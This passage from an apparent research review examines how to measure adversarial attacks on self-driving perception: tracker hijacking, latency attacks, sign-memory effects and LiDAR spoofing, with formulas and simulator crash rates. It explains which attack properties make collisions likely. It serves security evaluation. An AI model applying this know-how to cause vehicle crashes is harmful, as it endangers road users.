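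Simply hiding the object for fewer than R frames worked at most 25% of the time. It worked only because the car sometimes changed direction while the object was hidden, so the object reappeared away from its predicted position.

A per-frame score would badly understate this attack. Three frames out of 100 is a 3% success rate, and even those frames might not count as misses, because the detector still outputs a correctly labeled box near the object. A low per-frame score is therefore reassuring only about attacks that work by hiding the object for a long time.

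The near-perfect result came entirely from digital tests. *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the earlier team specified the positions of the false boxes by hand instead of producing them with a patch. When Ma, Wang and colleagues reproduced the earlier patch method, it worked in about 21% of digital attempts and never in physical tests. The 100% figure is best read as what an attacker could achieve with full control over the detector's boxes for three frames.

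*ControlLoc* also describes a stronger version, in which a monitor shows the pattern for a few frames during an ordinary advertisement. It succeeded in 98.1% of digital attempts across four detectors and four trackers, and needed 2.8 frames on average. Outdoor tests with a real target vehicle covered 72 combinations of light, background and viewing position, and the attack succeeded in 79% of the video clips. The weakness is common because 87% of the 15 leading trackers with public code on a standard benchmark use the same H and R design.

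The same team then measured how far the track drifted in the outdoor tests and inserted that drift into Apollo, which drove in the LGSVL simulator. According to the results section, the attack caused collisions in 72.1% of the runs in which the obstacle seemed to move away, and needless emergency stops in 82.9% of the runs in which it seemed to move into the lane. Neither happened without the attack. The abstract gives 72.5% and 96.3%, so the emergency-stop rate is uncertain by more than ten percentage points. At 10 km/h the attack often failed, partly because the tracker could recover before the car reached the obstacle.

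The time an attack needs to succeed is another useful metric, because it is easier than a frame count to compare with the time a car has to brake. *Physical hijacking attacks against object trackers* (2022), an earlier paper on trackers that follow a single object, reports a 92% success rate and an average time of 0.3 to 3 seconds, or 9 to 90 frames at 30 frames per second.

Attackers can also shift an object's perceived position without fooling a camera. Some proposed systems let cars share their sensor data by radio, and *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes an attack that corrupts the shared data. In closed-loop tests in the CARLA simulator, the attack made the victim brake for no reason on 9 of 12 roads, losing about half its speed within a second. It also made a stopped vehicle at the edge of the lane seem to be out of the way, which delayed braking in 4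 of 10 cases and cut the time left before impact from 2.6 seconds to below 1.5. The attack therefore caused needless braking more reliably than it delayed necessary braking, though both samples are small.

### Attacks that cause delay

A detector can find every real object and still leave the car in danger if its results arrive late. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues classify increased latency as a model-level failure, alongside wrong labels, but a count of missed frames would not include it.

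*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) exploits the reserved age to cause such a delay. The attack adds faint noise to the camera image, which makes the detector report many false objects. Detectors cap the number of boxes per frame, which limited how much earlier attacks of this kind could slow them. But the tracker keeps every false track for up to R frames, so the tracks can accumulate to roughly R times that cap. The tracker has to compare all of them with each new set of detections. A large R protects the car from missed detections but makes this attack more severe.

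On average, the attack slowed the tracking stage by a factor of about 450 and the whole camera pipeline by a factor of about 28. With one common combination of detector and tracker, perception took 1.08 seconds, compared with 0.41 seconds under the best earlier attack. A car at 30 mph travels more than 14 meters in 1.08 seconds.

To measure the effect on driving, the team inserted delays into Apollo in two simulated scenarios, one with another vehicle changing lanes and one at an intersection with a stop sign. The car crashed in 95% of runs on average, compared with about 30% for two earlier latency attacks and 0% with no attack. (The paper's introduction gives 70%, but its results table supports 95%.) These runs assumed that the attacker could alter the camera image digitally, and the team did not establish whether the attack would work on a road.

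*SlowPerception* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) came from the same lead authors about six months later, with discouraging results. It adapted the older attack to a projector and filmed it in parking lots. The attack delayed three trackers by an average of only 0.28 seconds. In a driving simulation with the fastest tracker's delay, the car never crashed in a lane-change scenario. It ran a stop sign in 20% of runs at 35 mph and never at 25 or 30 mph.

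The new projector attack caused an average delay of 2.5 seconds, and the car crashed or ran the stop sign in 97% of runs. A shorter delay was enough for this result, since the fastest tracker's delay averaged about 0.9 seconds. The comparison may favor the new attack because its designers also adapted the older one, but it still shows that the 95% crash rate depended on a delay that the older attack could not produce with a projector.

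*Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) helps explain why results vary so much. It tested an end-to-end driving network with an added delay and no attacker. Driving remained fairly safe with delays of up to 0.1 seconds, then deteriorated suddenly at around 0.15 seconds. The table below compares those tests with the two sets of Apollo tests. The 2023 rows use the detector and tracker from the 1.08-second example, and the 2024 rows cover only the lane change.

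| Test | Approximate delay | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end network | up to 0.1 s | 0–25% |
| End-to-end network | 0.2 s | 83–100% |
| Apollo, 2023 | 0.2 s | 10–20% |
| Apollo, 2023 | 0.4 s | 30–40% |
| Apollo, 2023 | 1.1 s | 90–100% |
| Apollo, 2024 | 0.2 s | 0% |
| Apollo, 2024 | 0.9 s | 80–100% |

A delay of 0.2 seconds was disastrous for the end-to-end network but caused few or no crashes in Apollo. One likely reason is that the network needs each new image to steer, whereas Apollo can follow its lane using a map and its own position even when it receives information about other vehicles late. The routes and traffic also differed. Delay is thus another component-level score, and its effect on driving depends on the stack and the scenario.

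Ratios such as "28 times slower" are even harder to interpret, because they also depend on how fast the system was before the attack. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey that lists both projector and digital attacks, warns against comparing such figures directly between papers.

Late data can also cause harm when the software runs at full speed. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an attacker who can send messages inside the car's software and replaces new LiDAR scans with old ones that carry new timestamps. In a simulation with the full Autoware stack, the car failed to notice an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another run, it braked for an object that was no longer there. These single demonstrations give no crash rate. Because every scan was a genuine recording, testing the detector on those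 scans alone would have found nothing wrong.

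## Sign memory in commercial cars

Apollo deletes a track after six missed frames, or 0.3 seconds at 20 frames per second. Some production cars remember a traffic sign for far longer, as Wang, Xie and colleagues found when they tested published attacks on commercial cars for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025). They proposed two new success rates that account for this memory, and some attacks score very differently under them.

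### Thirty tests on four cars

Many new cars have traffic sign recognition, which reads signs with a camera and shows them to the driver on the dashboard. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested it in four vehicle models from leading brands in the US, using stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They informed the manufacturers of the results but did not name the brands publicly.

The team had no access to the neural networks in these cars, so they used a black-box transfer attack, which reuses patterns designed against other detectors. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the target network.

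The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure, out of sight of public roads. The team drove each car past each sign three times. The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations of car and attack, and worked every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transferred attacks in the original papers.

These two averages measure different things. The 51.6% is the mean of three success rates against detectors: 18.9% for RP2 (Eykholt and colleagues' stickers), 46.1% for Zhao and colleagues' attack, and 89.8% for a later attack called FTE. The 6.67% is a share of drives past a sign. Some of the drop could therefore come from the change of measure, even if the cars' detectors were no harder to fool.

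The sample is also small. If the 30 combinations were a random sample of cars and attacks, two successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 21%. They were not a random sample, but even 21% is far below 51.6%. More runs would have been hard to arrange. Testing a set of 14 signs, two of them unaltered, took over two hours per car at three runs per sign. Thirty runs per sign would have taken at least ten hours, and the changing daylight would have affected the results. Earlier researchers who tried their attacks on commercial cars made only one run per attack.

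Each attack either always worked on a given car or never did, so the 6.67% success rate is not the chance of fooling any single car in the study. Both successes involved stop signs, and in those cases the commercial software was more vulnerable than the detectors that researchers usually test. Wang, Xie and colleagues speculate that manufacturers may have tuned the software to avoid false alarms or may be slow to adopt newer detectors.

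UC Irvine, where Wang did the work, gave a more alarming account. Its announcement (UC Irvine, 2025) said that cheap stickers can make some cars miss real signs and others detect nonexistent ones, leading to speeding or unintended emergency braking. The announcement mentions Waymo's robotaxis and Tesla's Autopilot but not the 28 failed combinations. Some commercial cars are vulnerable, as the announcement says, but the tests did not measure speeding or braking.

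### A memory tied to a place

Wang, Xie and colleagues think one major reason for the failures is a design they call spatial memorization. Once the car detects a sign, it keeps it in memory until the car passes the sign's position. The detector can then miss the sign in every later frame without changing what the driver sees.

Spatial memorization differs from a tracker's reserved age. Suppose a car detects a stop sign from 30 meters away, then waits for a minute behind a truck that blocks the view. Even a tracker with the two-second rule would drop the sign long before the truck moved. A car with spatial memorization would keep the sign in memory because the car had not yet reached it.

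The manufacturers do not publish their software, so the team inferred the design from tests on the cars. The tests also showed that a car needs at most one second to memorize a sign. The exact time matters a great deal for the new metrics, but the team could not determine it.

The signs stood on a parking roof only temporarily, so the cars' maps are unlikely to have included them. Sign memory also affects how researchers have to run their tests. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested commercial cars in a later study, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They moved the car away from the site after every run and checked that its memory was clear, because a sign stored during one run could otherwise have counted as a success in the next.

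### Every moment or any moment

With such a memory, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could memorize the sign, because after a single failure the car keeps the sign in memory for the rest of the approach. An appearing attack needs to succeed only once to put a nonexistent sign in the car's memory.

The new metrics turn this into arithmetic. They divide the approach into segments, each as long as the distance the car covers in the time it needs to memorize a sign. If the approach is D meters long, the car's speed is v and the memorization time is t, the number of segments is:

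n = D ÷ (v × t)

Let h₁, h₂ and so on be a hiding attack's success rates in the successive segments, and let a₁, a₂ and so on be the rates for an appearing attack. In this simplified notation, the two scores are:

SysHA = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₙ

SysAA = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₙ)

SysHA, the hiding score, is the chance that an attack succeeds in every segment. SysAA, the appearing score, is the chance that an attack succeeds in at least one segment. With 20 independent segments, a hiding attack with a 90% success rate per segment has a score of 0.9^20, or about 12%. An appearing attack with a 10% success rate per segment has a score of 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. To score 50%, a hiding attack would need a success rate of about 97% per segment, and an appearing attack just over 3%.

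The size of this difference depends on the memorization time. The table below applies the formulas to the last 30 meters before a sign, at 30 mph:

| Time needed to memorize a sign | Segments | Hiding attack, 90% per segment | Appearing attack, 10% per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 45 | 1% | 99% |
| 0.11 s | 20 | 12% | 88% |
| 0.5 s | 4.5 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 s | 2.2 | 79% | 21% |

The score for the same hiding attack can be 1% or 79%, depending on how long the car keeps a detected sign in memory, which nobody outside the manufacturer knows. Wang, Xie and colleagues therefore average each score over 60 combinations of three speeds (25, 30 and 35 mph) and 20 memorization times, from 0.05 seconds (one frame at 20 frames per second) to 1 second. This average is reasonable for ranking attacks, but it should not be read as the chance of fooling any particular car.

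Multiplying the rates also assumes that the segments are independent, but misses tend to cluster. If the 20 segments always succeeded or failed together, the hiding attack would score 90% instead of 12%, and the appearing attack 10% instead of 88%. Using a separate rate for each distance removes some of this dependence, but probably not all of it. In the tests on commercial cars, all three runs of every combination gave the same result, which suggests that fixed conditions matter more than chance. The real difference between hiding and appearing attacks is therefore probably smaller than the formulas give, but in the same direction.

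The hiding score is also less affected by the benign baseline than an average is. Distances at which the detector misses even an ordinary sign inflate an average, but they do not change the hiding score, because it is a product and multiplying by 100% has no effect. In the earlier RP2 test on YOLOv2, the averages for the RP2 sign and the ordinary sign were only about 5 points apart. If each of the nine distance ranges counts as one segment, the RP2 sign has a hiding score of about 0.7%, while the ordinary sign scores exactly zero because YOLOv2 always detected it at close range.

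### Old attacks rescored

Wang, Xie and colleagues printed several published stop-sign attacks and measured them outdoors from 30 meters or less. In white-box tests of hiding attacks, average per-frame success rates ranged from about 50% to 90%, similar to those in the original papers. Zhao and colleagues' attack averaged 87.1% per frame but scored 45.1% on the new metric, where RP2 and FTE scored 6.6% or less.

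The 45.1% is close to the formula's prediction. If the attack succeeded in 87.1% of frames at every distance, the formula would give a mean of about 48% over the 60 combinations of speed and time.

The team also tried the three hiding attacks on six detectors that the patterns were not designed for. The first column below gives the transfer rate that each original paper reported.

| Hiding attack | Original transfer rate | Per-frame rate, six detectors | SysHA, six detectors |
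|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 35.7% | 11.0% |
| Average | 51.6% | 39.1% | 12.6% |

On the same six detectors, the three attacks ranked in the reverse of their published order. FTE had by far the highest published rate but the lowest rate here. The differences between the three rates here are small, so the new order may not be meaningful, but the published order did not reliably predict which attack transfers best.

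The average score of 12.6% is much closer to the 6.67% measured on commercial cars than the per-frame average of 39.1%. Wang, Xie and colleagues take this as evidence that memory is a major cause of the low success rate on the cars. This is suggestive, but the two figures would also be close if these patterns rarely fooled the cars' detectors. Separating the two explanations would require measuring the cars' per-frame detections or switching off the memory, which only the manufacturers can do.

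For appearing attacks, the new metric raises the scores. Zhao and colleagues designed both kinds of attack, which allows a direct comparison:

| Test of Zhao and colleagues' attacks | Hiding, per frame | Hiding, SysHA | Appearing, per frame | Appearing, SysAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 87.1% | 45.1% | 29.1% | 87.6% |
| Transfer to six detectors | 38.9% | 12.4% | 31.7% | 64.2% |

The white-box hiding attack is three times as effective as the appearing attack by the per-frame rates. The new scores reverse the order, with the appearing attack about twice as effective, and about five times as effective when both are transferred to other detectors. Wang said in the UC Irvine announcement that sign memory makes faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected".

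Nesting, one of Zhao and colleagues' main ideas, improves an appearing attack much less under the new metric than under the average per-frame rate. It places a pattern that works at close range inside a larger one that works from farther away. Wang, Xie and colleagues added nesting to an RP2 appearing attack and measured the effect between 0 and 25 meters. The average per-frame rate rose from 67.6% to 82.8%, but the new score rose only from 98.2% to 100%. The simpler pattern already worked in every frame between 5 and 10 meters, and a single success anywhere is enough for full credit under the new metric.

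Sign memory has the opposite effect on defenses. A defense against hiding attacks has to restore the detection in only one segment, because the memory then preserves it, while a defense against appearing attacks has to work in every segment. A defense with mediocre results in a frame-by-frame test might therefore be quite good at protecting real signs and nearly useless against fake ones.

A very high score for an appearing attack may not mean much on its own, because an ordinary picture of a stop sign would also score close to 100%. Researchers also need to check that people don't see the pattern as a sign. Ma and colleagues showed images to 121 participants and asked whether each contained a real sign of the given type. The share who said yes was 90% for actual signs and 21% for the team's own patterns. It was 68% for one version of an earlier attack, mostly because the pattern still contained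 the word "STOP".

Per-frame scores remain in use. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes an attack that projects an infrared pattern onto a sign. The experimenters drove toward the sign from 30 meters away with a camera mounted at rear-view mirror height and reported the share of frames in which the attack fooled their own models. The hiding attack succeeded in 85.7% of frames at 30 km/h. If that rate were the same at every distance, the all-segments score would be 57% for a car that takes one second to memorize a sign and 0.4% for one that takes a tenth of a second.

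Most of the infrared tests were attempts to change what a sign appears to mean, for example from a speed limit of 100 km/h to one of 30. Neither of the new metrics covers such attacks. Wang, Xie and colleagues point out that the segment nearest the sign determines which limit the car remembers if later readings replace the one in memory, and the farthest segment determines it if they don't. With a stop sign, the driver might see both the correct and the incorrect sign on the display, and it is unclear whether that should count as a success.

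### From the display to the brakes

In the new "system-level" metrics of Wang, Xie and colleagues, the system is traffic sign recognition, which displays a symbol on a screen. In Shen and colleagues' terms, this is an intermediate level, because it includes the memory that follows the detector but not the planning and control that would make the car stop. In a car with driver assistance, a missing symbol may have no consequence if the driver sees the real sign. The metrics do not measure how a self-driving car would respond to a false symbol.

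In a follow-up test, Ma and colleagues tried an appearing attack called DiffSign on two commercial cars. DiffSign uses an image generator to make patterns that resemble logos or street art. Wang and one other researcher worked on both this test and the earlier study, so it is not an independent check. One of the cars could not recognize stop signs, so the team used patterns meant to be read as a 5 km/h speed limit and, on one of the cars, a "children crossing" sign. They drove past each pattern ten times while an observer in the back seat watched the displays. The false sign appeared in 97% of the runs.

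This fits the prediction that appearing attacks can do well against cars with memory. However, DiffSign's speed limit sign succeeded in over 96% of individual frames in all three lighting conditions, so the cars might have displayed the sign even with little help from memory. A better test of the prediction would be an attack that rarely succeeds in a single frame. DiffSign's stop-sign pattern came closer to this at night, when it worked in 47.8% of frames. Ma and colleagues argue that memory would raise that rate to 100%, but they did not test it on a car.

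Simulator tests measured whether a fake stop sign would make a car brake. Each attack was run ten times from varied starting positions, and a run counted as a success only if the simulated car stopped. DiffSign stopped the car in all ten runs. The appearing attack of Zhao and colleagues never did, and neither did two versions of another earlier attack, one of which had fooled detectors in 45.8% of digital tests on average.

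*Dynamic Deception* (2026), a simulation study of pedestrians who cooperate to make a car detect a stop sign, also counts an attack as successful only if the car comes to a complete stop. The study separately reports the driving model's frame-by-frame detections as the ratio of stop-sign detections to pedestrian detections.

Ma and colleagues attribute the older attacks' failure to their short range. In an outdoor comparison, the pattern of Zhao and colleagues worked only from about 15 meters, while DiffSign worked from as far as 30. The any-segment score doesn't reflect this difference, because a detection at 3 meters counts as much as one at 30. The score is therefore also a poor basis for dismissing Zhao and colleagues' nested pattern, which was meant to extend the attack's range. Between 15 and 20 meters, nesting raised the per-frame success rate from 66.9% to 88.3%. That increase makes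 little difference if the dashboard will show the sign anyway, but it could matter if the car has to detect the sign early enough to stop.

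## Speed, distance and braking

Missed detections do the most harm just before the last point at which the car can still stop for the sign. That point depends on the car's speed and brakes.

### Stopping distance

A car that travels at v meters per second and brakes at a constant a meters per second squared takes v ÷ a seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is v ÷ 2, so it covers a distance of:

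d = v² ÷ (2a)

Because the speed is squared, a car at 35 mph needs about twice the distance of a car at 25 mph. Wang and colleagues use two braking rates in their simulations, 6.0 m/s² as the maximum and 3.4 m/s² as a safe rate:

| Speed | Distance at 6.0 m/s² | Distance at 3.4 m/s² | Added by each half-second of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (11.2 m/s) | 10 m | 18 m | 5.6 m |
| 30 mph (13.4 m/s) | 15 m | 26 m | 6.7 m |
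| 35 mph (15.6 m/s) | 20 m | 36 m | 7.8 m |

Highway engineers also use the gentler rate. About 90% of drivers brake harder than this, and braking at this rate lets them keep control of the steering on a wet road, according to *4.11 Sight Distance* in the Texas Department of Transportation's design guidance. Most cars can brake at 0.7 g (6.9 m/s²) or better in an emergency, according to the US Federal Highway Administration's *Chapter 4. Engineering and Technical Concepts*, so even the higher rate is below their limit. The agency's figures are 0.22 g for snow and 0.15 g for ice. At 30 mph, a car would need 42 meters to stop on snow and 61 meters on ice, so on ice it would have to start braking before the point where Wang and colleagues began filming.

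A car traveling at v meters per second keeps its full speed until the brakes engage, so a delay of t seconds adds v × t meters. TxDOT allows human drivers 2.5 seconds to react, which adds 34 meters at 30 mph. Software reacts faster, but Apollo's tracker requires four detections. At 20 frames per second, these take about 0.2 seconds and add 2.7 meters at 30 mph, not counting the time for processing or for the brakes to respond.

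### The system-critical range

The system-critical range, within which hiding the sign can still change the outcome, starts at the minimum braking distance. A car that gets closer than this without braking will cross the stop line even if it then detects the sign in every frame.

*Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (2025) expresses the same limit in terms of time, as the last moment when braking can prevent a crash. After that, a crash is unavoidable unless someone steers away or the other vehicle changes its motion. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) describes a late detection on a real automated car. A printed patch made the software classify a red light as green at medium distances, so the car kept its speed. The software later detected the red light, but the car stopped past the stop line, inside the intersection.

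The far end of the range is roughly where the detector first finds an ordinary sign. Beyond that distance, an attacker has no detections to prevent. The tracker's memory could also limit the range, because a detection matters only if the track survives until the car has to brake. With a two-second memory, a track lasts while the car travels 31 meters at 35 mph. Wang and colleagues assumed a long memory of this kind because an attacker may not know the tracker's settings, so the detector alone determined the far end.

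Most of the published 71.2% average for RP2, the sticker attack on YOLOv2, comes from misses at distances where they could not affect whether the car stops in time. At 25 mph the car needs 10 meters to stop, and YOLOv2 never detected even an ordinary sign beyond 20 meters, so only misses between 10 and 20 meters could matter. Those misses contribute 10 points to the average. Misses beyond 20 meters contribute 55.5 points, and misses within 10 meters contribute the other 6.

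Wang and colleagues' range-limited scores don't quite follow their own definition. The scores match plain averages that start at 5 meters for every detector, although the car needs 10 meters to stop even at 25 mph. Starting the averages at the braking distance instead raises RP2's score from 33.1% to 44.6%, but it raises the ordinary sign's score more, from 32.5% to 48.7%.

The near end also makes the score depend on speed. The next table recalculates it for the FTE attack on YOLOv5, using the published rates for each distance and braking at 6.0 m/s²:

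| Speed | Range | FTE sign missed | Ordinary sign missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published range, all speeds | 5–35 m | 26.6% | 9.9% |
| 25 mph | 10–35 m | 32.0% | 11.9% |
| 30 mph | 15–35 m | 40.0% | 14.9% |
| 35 mph | 20–35 m | 53.2% | 19.9% |

The stickers and the detector are the same in every row. The score rises with speed because the detector does best close to the sign, and at higher speeds those close detections come too late to count.

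Weaker braking has a similar effect. At 35 mph, the FTE sign never made the simulated car cross the line when the braking rate was 6.0 m/s². At 3.4 m/s², the car crossed it in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with Autoware's. The attack may not have caused all of these violations. A car braking at 3.4 m/s² needs 36 meters to stop, and at 35 to 40 meters YOLOv5 detected even an ordinary sign in only a quarter of frames. Wang and colleagues list no benign baseline for this test. At that braking rate, the formula would predict a violation in every run, because the detector almost never detected the FTE sign beyond 30 meters. The simulated car must therefore have had some margin that the formula leaves out.

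### When the car is already braking

The range describes a car that keeps its speed until it detects something. A car that has started to brake has a shorter stopping distance, so an attack has to interrupt the braking until the car can no longer stop in time. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) calculated how long that takes for a car approaching a stopped vehicle. Their car starts at 40 km/h, brakes gently at 2.01 m/s² and can brake at 2.86 m/s² in an emergency. If it loses track of the stopped vehicle, it may accelerate again. The interruption becomes dangerous once the remaining distance is less than v² ÷ (2a), where v is the car's current speed and a is its emergency braking rate.

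In the worst case, an interruption of 0.48 seconds is enough to cause a collision. It starts 19.65 meters from the stopped vehicle, when the car has slowed to about 8 m/s and could still stop within 11 meters. After half a second of acceleration, the car needs about 15 meters to stop, which is about the distance it has left.

At 10 frames per second, 0.48 seconds is about 5 frames. The tracker in this example keeps an object through 9 missed frames, so the detector has to miss the vehicle at least 14 times. Even 14 misses may be harmless if they come in separate runs. Two runs of nine, for example, would not cause a crash, because the tracker would keep tracking the vehicle through most of each run.

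Salay and colleagues base a component-level metric on this analysis. They test the detector only on frames from the dangerous situation and count only misses of the vehicle directly ahead. They then use the miss rate to calculate an upper limit on the chance of 14 misses during the 55 frames of the approach. If misses are independent, a 10% miss rate gives a limit of about 0.1%, and a 30% miss rate gives about 80%. The independence assumption is doubtful, but unlike an ordinary average, the method connects a per-frame rate to a crash.

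### How often the camera sees each size

Researchers who design or score an attack often work with the sign's size in the image instead of its distance. The two are related by the geometry of a pinhole camera. If the sign is L meters wide and D meters away, and the camera's focal length is f (measured in pixels), the sign's width in the image is:

s = f × L ÷ D

At half the distance, the sign looks twice as wide. Wang and colleagues use this relation to work out how many frames a real approach contains at each size. Suppose the car starts D₀ meters from the sign and travels at a constant speed v, while the camera takes η frames per second. After F frames the car has covered v × F ÷ η meters, so the distance left is D₀ − v × F ÷ η. Setting this equal to f × L ÷ s and solving for F gives the number of frames recorded by the time the sign has grown to size s:

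F = (η ÷ v) × (D₀ − f × L ÷ s)

The derivative of F shows how many frames the camera records per pixel of growth:

dF/ds = η × f × L ÷ (v × s²)

The number of frames at a given size s falls as 1/s². The camera captures fewer frames when the car drives faster, but the proportion of frames at each size stays the same.

As an illustration, take a sign that is 30 pixels wide at 45 meters, a car at 25 mph and a camera that takes 20 frames per second:

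| Width in the image | Distance to the sign | Frames | Share of frames | Share if sizes are sampled evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–60 pixels | 45–22.5 m | 40 | 62% | 25% |
| 60–90 pixels | 22.5–15 m | 13 | 21% | 25% |
| 90–120 pixels | 15–11.3 m | 7 | 10% | 25% |
| 120–150 pixels | 11.3–9 m | 4 | 6% | 25% |

An attack that hides only signs less than 60 pixels wide would succeed in 62% of the frames on this approach, but in 25% of frames if sign sizes were sampled evenly.

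Earlier attackers sampled sign sizes evenly when they optimized their patterns. Over one range that Wang and colleagues tried, 30 to 416 pixels, even sampling makes 82% of the signs wider than 100 pixels, but the sign is that wide in only about 25% of the frames in a constant-speed approach. Wang and colleagues recorded the sign's size during 30 simulated drives at 25 mph, and the distribution resembled the 1/s² curve. Constant speed is a reasonable assumption for a hiding attack, because a car that has not detected the sign would not slow down for it.

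Realistic weights alone do not make a score relevant, because they give the most weight to small, distant signs, which the detector may miss anyway. When designing an attack, Wang and colleagues therefore convert the system-critical range from meters to pixels and apply the 1/s² weights only within it.

### Searching for the errors that cause a crash

A formula gives the critical conditions for a car that brakes at a constant rate toward a fixed line. For a more complicated controller, researchers can find these conditions by simulation. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, did this for an automatic emergency-braking system. They tried to break, or "falsify", the requirement that the distance to a stationary car ahead always stay above zero.

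A direct search is hopeless, because it would have to cover every possible camera image as well as every speed and distance. Dreossi and colleagues split the problem up:

1. They simulate the system with a perfect image classifier and record which combinations of starting speed and distance end safely.
2. They repeat the simulations with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. They keep the combinations that are safe with the perfect classifier and unsafe with the wrong one. Outside this "region of uncertainty", the classifier's answer does not affect whether the car crashes.
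4. They look for images from that region that the real classifier gets wrong, by varying the position of the car ahead and the brightness.
5. They run the full simulation with those errors to see which ones cause a collision.

The region of uncertainty plays the same role as the system-critical range, but it comes from the controller's simulated behavior instead of a stopping formula. The emergency-braking system used radar for obstacles within 30 meters and relied on the camera only beyond that. A classifier called AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road. Some of its errors in dark images caused collisions and others did not:

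| Starting speed | Starting distance | Result of the misclassification |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | Collision |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Collision |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Collision |
| 24 mph | 35 m | No collision |
| 25 mph | 45 m | No collision |
| 28 mph | 50 m | No collision |

For two of the collisions, Dreossi and colleagues shifted the lead car sideways in the image, to a position where AlexNet recognized it. The simulated car then stopped in time from the same speed and distance, so the misclassification had caused the collisions. A second classifier missed a car at 4.88 meters, but this did not affect the outcome because the system was using radar at that distance.

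The stopping formula would not have predicted this pattern. At 25 mph, a car whose radar detects the obstacle at 30 meters needs to brake at only 2.1 m/s² to stop in time. Yet the car crashed at that speed when it started 40 meters away, and avoided a crash at almost the same speed when it started 35 meters away. The system goes through warning and braking modes before it brakes fully, and when it switches modes presumably matters as much as the distance.

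In a second experiment, a car in a driving simulator had to brake for cows. Its classifier was right on 95% of validation images, but most of the misclassified images that the search found led to a collision in simulation. These searches show that a dangerous error exists, but do not estimate how often it would occur. Dreossi and colleagues looked for naturally occurring mistakes, not attacks, but an attacker could use the same method to choose which mistakes to cause.

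### Success rate within the critical range

The simplest way to improve on a hiding attack's overall average ASR is to count only frames within the system-critical range. This requires only a video with known distances, a stated speed and a braking rate, not a driving stack. Evaluations should also report how often the detector misses the ordinary sign over the same range.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, report nearly everything this score requires. They used a roadside laser to hide a pedestrian from the LiDAR of a passing car, gave the results for each 10-meter range and marked the car's braking distance, 20 meters at 60 km/h. They tested one version of the attack on each of two LiDARs:

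| Distance to the pedestrian | LiDAR 1: missed under attack | LiDAR 1: missed without attack | LiDAR 2: missed under attack | LiDAR 2: missed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |

The attack on the second LiDAR averages 87% over these distances, against a baseline of 26%. But in the last 10 meters before the braking point, the detector missed the pedestrian no more often than it did without the attack. The average gives those meters the same weight as any others, although they are the car's last chance to detect the pedestrian in time to stop. Similarly, FTE at 35 mph scores 53% within the critical range, but YOLOv5 still detected the sign in 88% of frames at 20 to 25 meters, and the car never crossed the line.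 Researchers therefore need the rate at each distance, even within the critical range.

Sato and colleagues' braking distance also leaves out reaction time. Adding half a second for it would move the near end of the range from 20 meters to 28.

Excluding everything inside the braking distance makes sense if the only question is whether the car crosses a line, but it makes less sense for a pedestrian, because a late detection still reduces the harm. A car at 30 mph that starts braking at 6.0 m/s² 10 meters from a pedestrian will hit them at about 17 mph instead of 30. The exclusion also suits only hiding attacks, since a false obstacle that appears very close can cause hard braking.

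*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach and tests only the last 20 meters before a pedestrian, on the grounds that attacks at longer distances are unlikely to pose much safety risk. That choice was reasonable for the test car, which was moving at about 7 km/h and could stop in less than half a meter. At 30 mph, a car would need 15 of those 20 meters to brake.

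Some newer tests record how well the car stops. *AdROD* (2026) sorts stops into safe, marginal (on or slightly past the line) and missed, and reports the average distance to the line. Without a defense, the rates of marginal and missed stops depended mainly on the car's speed. *RACF* (2026) counts late braking as a failure and reports the delay before the brakes engage.

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores a missed object by the hardest braking it later requires. At 30 mph, a car that starts braking 25 meters from a stop line must decelerate at 3.6 m/s², and one that starts at 16 meters must decelerate at 5.6 m/s². Both stop in time, but the second leaves a driver close behind much less room to react.

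## Stop-sign and pedestrian experiments that measured both levels

Two studies measured published stop-sign attacks by how often the detector missed the sign and by whether a simulated car stopped. Shen and colleagues did this in a case study in their 2022 survey, and Wang and colleagues ran a larger experiment in 2023. The papers share four authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

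### Three attacks at five speeds

Shen and colleagues built an open-source test platform called PASS and tested it on three attacks. They ran Chen and colleagues' ShapeShifter attack against Faster R-CNN and Eykholt and colleagues' RP2 stickers against YOLOv2. They could not reproduce Zhao and colleagues' attack on YOLOv3 at its original strength, so they made the simulated detector miss the sign as often as Zhao and colleagues had reported at each distance and angle.

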